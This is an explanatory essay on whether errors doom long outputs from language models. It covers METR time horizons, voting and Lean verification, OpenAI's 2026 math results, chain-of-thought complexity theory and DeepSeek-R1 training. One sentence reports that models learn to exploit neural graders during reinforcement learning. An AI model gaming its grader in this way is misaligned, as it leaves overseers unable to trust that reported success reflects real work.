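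The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the collection has few very long tasks, and that the human times for these are more often estimated than measured. The best models were also close to solving every task in the collection. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

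On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

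Two reanalyses test how much the results depend on METR's choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain. They would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it tenfold again to 5 hours. The early part of the rise thus overstates the progress in ability, but the similar difficulty of short tasks cannot explain the growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

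### From a constant hazard to a declining one

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025) that METR's data fit a simple model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

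The proposal also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, since 0.8³ is about a half, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Because both horizons were doubling every seven months, agents would need about 14 months to go from 50% to 80% reliability on tasks of a given length. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. However, he noticed that people's success rates in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict.

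He withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February 2026, after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last, in which the hazard can rise or fall. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = (½)^((t/T)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant when the shape parameter k equals 1 and declines when k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, usually around 0.6, while the people had 0.37. With a 50% horizon of one hour and k = 0.6, the predicted success rate on a four-hour task is 0.5 to the power 4^0.6 (about 2.3), or about 20%. The table gives other cases with the same horizon.

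| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI models (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

Models therefore do better on long tasks than LeCun's formula would predict from their 50% horizon, and worse on short ones. Models improved because their hazard fell at every length. Their k changed little, and the difference in shape between models and people remained.

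A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as recovery from mistakes, so the curves alone don't show that agents recover or that people recover better. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers, and has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on one kind and a 10% chance on the other. Its overall success rate is 50% at one hour and 33% at four, even though the hazard is constant on each kind. Ord described this effect in 2025, and METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The human curve is further complicated because it averages over people of different abilities.

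The data provide very little evidence about high reliability, which much useful work requires. With a one-hour horizon and k = 0.6, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord reports that its 99% horizon is twenty times as long, or about a minute in this example. The curves agree in the middle, where most of the evidence lies, and diverge at the ends.

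METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Defects in the test would also matter much more, since one impossible task in a hundred would account for all the failures allowed. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but that is an extrapolation.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. The people it times have no prior knowledge of the project, so they resemble new hires more than experienced employees. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the overall quality of the work instead of running automatic tests.

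The tasks also come largely from programming, a field that LeCun exempts from his objection. The growth in horizons still counts strongly against a general law that errors ruin any long output, but it is much weaker evidence about work that nobody can easily check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures don't support the premise about compounding errors either, since poor judgement can spoil short work as easily as long work.

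OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's internal research tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work was thus still below four hours in October, well short of METR's 12 hours for a model released in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

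Naam is right about the level, but the trend is less clear. A Weibull curve through OpenAI's two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of roughly 35 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is growth at least as fast as METR's. These estimates are crude because each curve rests on only two points, and Naam's comparison uses 80% reliability from June onwards.

OpenAI's figures are also evidence against a constant hazard. If doubling the length of a task squared the chance of success, as Ord's original proposal implied, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would mean 21% on the longer ones, well below OpenAI's estimate of 35%. The mixture of tasks probably explains part of the difference here too, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users.

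## Checking, voting and search as error correction

Engineers have long built reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Suppose a radio link flips one bit in 100. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, a bit arrives wrong only when at least two of its three copies flip. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so sending three copies cuts errors more than thirtyfold. Codes used in practice add fewer extra bits, but they also need redundancy and errors that are mostly independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) notes that error correction lets people treat digital communication and computation as deterministic even though bits flip all the time. It proposes treating the output of language models the same way.

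### Voting, selection and backtracking

The closest equivalent of the repeated bit is majority voting, in which a program puts the same question to the model several times and takes the most common answer. If each sample has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five samples is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98% of the time. A correct answer with only a 40% chance per sample still tends to win if the wrong answers are scattered, but it tends to lose if the other 60% of samples all contain the same mistake, and drawing more samples then makes the wrong result more likely. Voting also requires checking whether two answers agree, which is easy for numbers but hard for long programs, since two correct programs are rarely identical.

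In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and a verifier picks one, so a correct answer has to turn up only once. If 5% of samples are right, the chance of at least one correct answer among 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. But the verifier still has to identify it. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. When 5% of samples are right, 84% of the accepted answers are right. When one sample in 1,000 is right, only 9% of the accepted answers are, so harder problems need a stricter verifier.

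Some developers have the model grade its own answers. In *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, a Today Headline essay on the 2025 contest, a mathematics professor compares this to several students working separately and submitting only the best solution. Self-grading is weaker than an outside check because the misconception that produced a wrong answer may also lead the model to approve it.

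Tree search applies the check to unfinished work. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. If a verifier can test each step as soon as the model writes it, the program needs an average of two tries per step, or about 20 step attempts in all. Sometimes a mistake shows only later, and the program has to backtrack to an earlier branching point and try another continuation, which the basic generation loop cannot do. How much the search saves depends on how early the verifier can detect a dead end. If it can check only finished solutions, tree search loses this advantage over best-of-n.

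Mathematics has an unusually strict verifier in Lean. A proof in Lean is a piece of code, and a small core program checks every inference in it against fixed rules. When the check fails, Lean reports where, and the model can try again. Almost no invalid proof gets through, so Lean can pick out a correct attempt even if only one in many thousands is correct. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues recommend formal proofs as a remedy for language models' unreliability and describe their work as the first large-scale test of the method on open problems. But Lean accepts whatever axioms the writer adds and lets the writer mark a gap with the word "sorry", so readers must look for both. Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

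### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues combined voting with very small steps in a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, reasoning models had to write out the whole solution. They usually solved puzzles with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

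In MAKER, each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The program discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, and repeats the call until one reply has k more votes than any other. It then passes that reply's position to the next call.

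The formula for this kind of vote has a short derivation. Suppose that the correct reply has probability p and that there is only one wrong reply, with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct reply k ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong reply k ahead. The original has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, and one of the replies always wins eventually, so

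P(correct reply wins) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of an error-free run is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. The figures below are for 20 disks with p at 99%.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

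Each extra vote added to the lead an answer needs to win divides the error rate by 99. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. LeCun's formula still applies to the chain of steps, with the error rate after voting in place of e. But voting can make that rate as low as the task requires, with modest extra computation and without changing the model.

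For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training that made an error in roughly one in 1,000 replies of normal length. With k set to 3, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

The errors were not fully independent. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly with these steps. It barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

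Meyerson and colleagues supplied much of this solution themselves. They wrote the strategy into every prompt, decided that one move would count as one step, and chose what information to pass from call to call. The model only had to carry out instructions, which a short conventional program could also do. The researchers acknowledge this, and that their method needs a correct reply to be likely at every step, with no wrong reply more likely. In preliminary experiments, they let agents break up the task themselves and got what they call promising results on multiplying large numbers. They say it is an open question whether important real problems can be broken up in this way.

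### When the same mistake wins every vote

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a simple puzzle that violates the condition. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other on a row of 2n + 1 cells, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, only 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy and each call covered one move.

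Most steps had error rates close to zero, but at a few hard steps the models were wrong more than half the time. These errors occurred when a move added a checker to a long block of one colour. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one too many. Voting can't correct errors this frequent. When p is 40%, the formula gives the correct reply a 23% chance of winning at k = 3 and less than 2% at k = 10.

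Each call receives only the current position, so a wrong position becomes the starting point for every later call. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Success depended less on the route's length than on whether it contained a hard step. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of runs at n = 13, 100% at n = 14, 0% at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16.

Their method, LEAD, restores some of the context. If all the votes on a move agree, the program accepts it. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. The program discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. Starting earlier can make a hard step easier. GPT-5.2 got its worst step at n = 15 right half the time when it started there, and almost always when it started two moves earlier. With o4-mini at n = 13, LEAD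 succeeded in 76% of runs, whereas voting on isolated moves never did.

This complicates the finding by Sinha and colleagues that a record of past mistakes makes models worse. A model needs some history to notice its errors, but too much history spreads them. LEAD also uses many tokens. It took about 7 million per solution with o4-mini at n = 13, nearly five times as many as voting alone, and 43.5 million with GPT-5.2 at n = 17, or roughly 135,000 per move. It still fails when every vote agrees on the same wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models fail at largely different steps, so a vote among several models might use fewer tokens and be more reliable. They also suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors, but they didn't test this.

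### What Lean has checked in 2026

Research mathematics is a much harder test than puzzles because nobody supplies the strategy. Some benchmarks make checking easy by choosing problems whose answers are hard to find but simple to verify. For instance, each problem in a set of 50 unsolved problems from the FrontierMath benchmark comes with a verifier program. But most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which such a program can't test. When OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

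In August OpenAI published ten results on old problems, each with a proof in Lean. According to Quartz (2026), the code contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts for a missing proof. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model generated the mathematical arguments and its staff helped write the papers and formalise the proofs.

OpenAI made a bigger claim on 8 September, when *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, again with a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 agents had worked on it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The search took 88 hours, and formalisation and checking took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* (2026). OpenAI put the output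 at 130 billion tokens, according to *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* on noze's company blog. The agents presumably discarded nearly everything they wrote. If every token had needed to be right, an error rate of one in a billion would have left practically no chance of success.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has verified one of them and human readers have to judge the other. How much the system found by itself is also disputed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

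On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. The error compounded in the way LeCun describes, except that it spread from paper to paper. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

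Lean versions exist for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For these, the remaining questions are whether the formal statement matches the claim and whether the result matters. For the others, readers mostly have to trust OpenAI. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

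Another language model is a poor substitute for either kind of check. Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse”?* reports that when a mathematician at Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, the model called it a serious hallucination. It takes an expert or a Lean proof to determine whether the proof or the model's answer is wrong.

The formally checked results are strong evidence against the view that errors must ruin long outputs. They are weaker evidence about how often the model is right, since the successes come from thousands of attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the model corrected most of its errors within its own chain of thought, with little help from an outside search. Sutherland advises treating the claim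 as unverified until people can run the model themselves.

OpenAI's most ambitious claim has no public evidence supporting it yet. On 26 October the company said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

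### Tasks without a cheap verifier

Few fields have anything like Lean. No program can check a medical diagnosis, a legal strategy or a company's plan the way Lean checks a proof, and the real outcome may take years to appear or be impossible to reverse. Developers can train a second model to score such work, but that brings back false acceptances, and the more candidates a search produces, the more likely it is to find a bad one that the scorer accepts. Voting needs no verifier, but it doesn't remove errors that all the samples share.

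LeCun also objects that search over strings of tokens is inefficient, and he dismissed chain of thought in much the same way. He is partly right, since 135,000 tokens for one move in a children's puzzle is excessive. But showing that a method is inefficient doesn't show that it is doomed. The computation MAKER needs grows almost in line with the length of the task, and a method that wastes most of its output can still be worth using if the result is valuable and easy to check. Models can also be trained on the verified answers, which lowers their error rate before any search begins.

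LeCun's slide allowed that a major redesign could fix the problem of errors, and he could count voting or an external verifier as such a redesign. His word "doomed" would then apply only to a model that writes its answer in one pass without checking, and MAKER wouldn't contradict it. MAKER is also weak evidence against his stronger claim that a language model can't be the core of a human-level system, because people supplied the strategy and a conventional program kept track of the position.

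The mathematical results are harder for LeCun to set aside in this way. By OpenAI's account, the model produced the arguments, while Lean could only accept a proof or report where it failed. A verifier of that kind doesn't find proofs, so the model was the core of the system in the ordinary sense. LeCun can reply that he exempts mathematics, but then the premise about errors applies only to work where mistakes are hard to detect. The difficulty in such work is judging the output, and a system that isn't autoregressive would face it too.

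## Fixed computation per token and reasoning-trained models

LeCun's second premise is that a model uses a fixed amount of computation for each token. In the Fridman interview, he argued that the computation needed for an answer is the size of the network times the number of tokens, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. People, by contrast, spend more time on harder problems.

### What one token costs

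Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. A new token goes through each layer once, which is called a forward pass. Most of the computation is multiplication by the network's parameters. Each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass needs about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters. A model with 70 billion active parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

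Many networks use only some of their parameters, the "active" ones, for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 therefore performs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token.

The rule leaves out the comparisons that attention makes, which increase in number as the preceding text gets longer. In a network with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per position, comparing one new token with 10,000 earlier ones adds about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly a fifth of the number the rule gives for a 70-billion-parameter model. The computation per token is therefore not quite constant, but the extra work depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question.

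A 70-billion-parameter model that answers "yes" or "no" immediately performs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, it performs 1.4 × 10¹⁵, or 10,000 times as many. The computation per token is fixed, but the total can vary with the question. Whether this answers LeCun's objection depends on what the model can do with the additional tokens that it can't do in one pass.

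### Shallow circuits and written steps

Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with input size, gives a fairly precise answer by comparing the transformer to a circuit of logic gates. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

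A longer input makes such a circuit wider but not deeper. The circuit can still add or multiply long numbers, because that work splits into parts that run in parallel. It has trouble with long computations in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Earlier researchers had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines which further problems a transformer can solve if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, using two larger classes, L and P. L contains the problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. P contains those it can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length, including most problems with practical algorithms.

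| Written steps for an input of length n | Steps at n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithm of n | About 10 | At most the problems in L |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Among others, anything a machine with finitely many states can compute |
| n² | About 1 million | Among others, whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P |

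The proof in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows why the steps help. The gates of any circuit can be numbered so that each comes after the gates that feed it. The model writes each gate's output as one token, in that order. To compute the next gate, attention looks up the two earlier values it needs, and the rest of the network combines them. A circuit with T gates takes about T tokens, however deep it is. Once the model has written a value, the next pass can read it as input and apply all its layers to it.

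Feeding each token back into the network, the practice LeCun objects to, thus supplies the depth that a single pass lacks. Abandoning it would not remove the limit on depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that refines a whole text in a fixed number of rounds is still a shallow circuit. The same reasoning applies to a system that refines an abstract representation with a fixed network for a fixed number of steps.

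However, these theorems only establish that suitable networks exist. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual architecture. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length and store the circuit's wiring inside it, so someone must already know the circuit to build the network. The reasoning can also be very long. If a problem needs n³ steps for an input of n tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a billion tokens of reasoning, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model that many times is probably intractable in practice.

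### Shuffling five cups

A problem about five cups shows the difference between one pass and many. The cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction gives a new order for them. The instruction 2 3 1 4 5 means that the cup in place 2 moves to the front, the cup in place 3 comes next, the cup in place 1 comes third, and the last two stay where they are. Three instructions might go like this:

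- Start: A B C D E
- After 2 3 1 4 5: B C A D E
- After 1 2 4 5 3: B C D E A
- After 2 1 3 4 5: C B D E A

Suppose the list has 1,000 instructions. If a model writes down the new order after each instruction, every step is easy because it needs only the latest order and the next instruction. With one token per letter, the model writes 5,000 tokens in total.

A model that answers immediately must work out the final order from the list of instructions within its fixed number of layers. It can merge neighbouring instructions in pairs instead of following them one at a time, which reduces 1,000 instructions to 500, then 250, and to a single one after ten rounds. But a million instructions take twenty rounds, and the model still has the same number of layers.

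Some problems of this kind have a shortcut. A network can add up a list of numbers by counting how often each number occurs, because their order doesn't matter. The order of shuffles does matter, but shuffles of up to four cups can still be broken into parts that behave like addition. Nobody knows of a way to do this for five cups.

Nobody has proved that constant-depth circuits can't track shuffles of five cups. David Barrington showed in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If constant-depth circuits could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, so the limit on five-cup shuffles depends on a conjecture. Li and colleagues proved, without relying on a conjecture, that the network cannot tell whether a sufficiently long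 string contains an odd number of ones if it stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits.

The limit is also about lists that grow without end, so it does not give the length at which a particular network fails. Ten rounds of merging would be enough for 1,000 instructions, and a large network has far more than ten layers.

### What networks learn in practice

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-item problem. Without written steps, the networks were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, even shallow networks solved it. To check whether the steps helped simply by giving the networks more to learn from, the researchers gave other networks the intermediate orders as training targets but did not let them read these orders back as input. Those networks did much worse, so the benefit came from reading the steps.

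He and his colleagues used the 60 shuffles of five items that can be made with an even number of swaps, where guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time. Four-layer networks trained to write each intermediate result were right every time, on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy dropped to 1.5–1.9%. Networks that wrote only some of the intermediate results also did no better than guessing.

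Without written steps, networks correctly tracked about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These networks handle several shuffles per layer, so the layers evidently merge some of them. But going from four layers to eight raised the number less than fourfold, whereas doubling it with each added layer would have raised it 16-fold.

Training can also miss a solution that exists. For another set of 60 operations, mathematicians know a shallow circuit that solves the problem, yet networks without written steps got only a quarter of the long lists right. Large models have a similar gap even when they can write out steps. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a version of the five-item problem about rotating an object, with every fact it needed in the prompt. In theory, a few dozen tokens are enough for either four or eight rotations, but with its full chain of thought the model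 was right 62% of the time for four and 29% for eight.

Written steps matter for ordinary mathematics too. When He et al. replaced Qwen3-32B's reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high school students, fell by 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning made almost no difference, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting them. This is weaker evidence than the permutation experiments, since nobody knows how many AIME problems a single pass could solve, and a model trained to reason in writing may not have learned to answer without it.

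### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

Expressive power is useful only if a model learns to write helpful steps, and DeepSeek published a fairly simple recipe for teaching this. It began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned on sample answers. Each prompt used a template with instructions to reason first and then answer. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked the final answers by comparing numbers with the known solution or running code on test cases. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format, with no grading of the reasoning itself.

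The training method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and, ignoring format, each of these gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards don't differ, so the method needs questions that the model gets right sometimes but not always.

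DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its responses also grew to thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek did not reward length. They increasingly contained checks and alternative approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common at one stage.

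The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mainly to make its reasoning readable and its answers more helpful. It scored 79.8% on AIME, so nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the original training method.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model writes fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones, though it still reasons at excessive length on some easy questions. LeCun said in March 2024 that language models lacked this adjustment to difficulty. Reasoning models of this kind did not yet exist, and his description was fair for models that answered straight away.

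The recipe depends on reliable checking. DeepSeek avoided grading the reasoning tasks with another neural network because models learn to exploit such graders, and it describes large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks like writing as an open challenge. LeCun finds language models good at mathematics and code. The dependence on reliable checking may explain this better than his premise about computation does, since the computation per token is the same in every subject.

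### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the improvement has a hard limit. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step: Towers of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.

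"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, using 25 samples for each puzzle size and a limit of 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model failed almost completely.

Reasoning models wrote less as they approached the puzzle size at which they failed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping did not help. Puzzles with longer solutions were not always harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the Towers of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect this is because the web contains few examples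 of larger River Crossing puzzles.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The Apple team had counted models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs, which has no solution when the boat holds three people. For the Towers of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that models stop early to avoid very long outputs, and quoted output from one to that effect. When he asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models did very well.

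The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the cases it covers, but the one about the Towers of Hanoi is much weaker. Most models failed before reaching nine disks, even though a 12-disk solution, at ten tokens per move, takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this, and also that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Writing a program to solve the Towers of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model can do it from memory without being able to carry out the moves.

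Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each case ten times. To keep each output short, they asked for only a few moves of the Towers of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks and often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

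River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

The collapse on the Towers of Hanoi was therefore partly real, but fixed computation per token explains it poorly. Each move requires little computation, and the full solution for eight disks has only 255 moves. MAKER solved the 20-disk version using only a small model. The failures seem to come more from accumulated errors and poor use of the available tokens. If a model stops with most of its token budget unused, more computation per token would not obviously help.

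### New ability or better sampling

Other critics accept the gains from reinforcement learning but deny that the gains reflect new ability. The dispute centers on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt on each of 100 problems, while the trained version has a 70% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2 on average and the trained model 42. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model 60. In this example, training makes the model far more useful but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

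Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this sort of narrowing in mathematics and programming. The base models could already generate the reasoning that the trained models produced, and six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's chains of thought, could add new reasoning patterns.

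DeepSeek partly agrees. It says its base model, V3-Base, had substantial unused potential and was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

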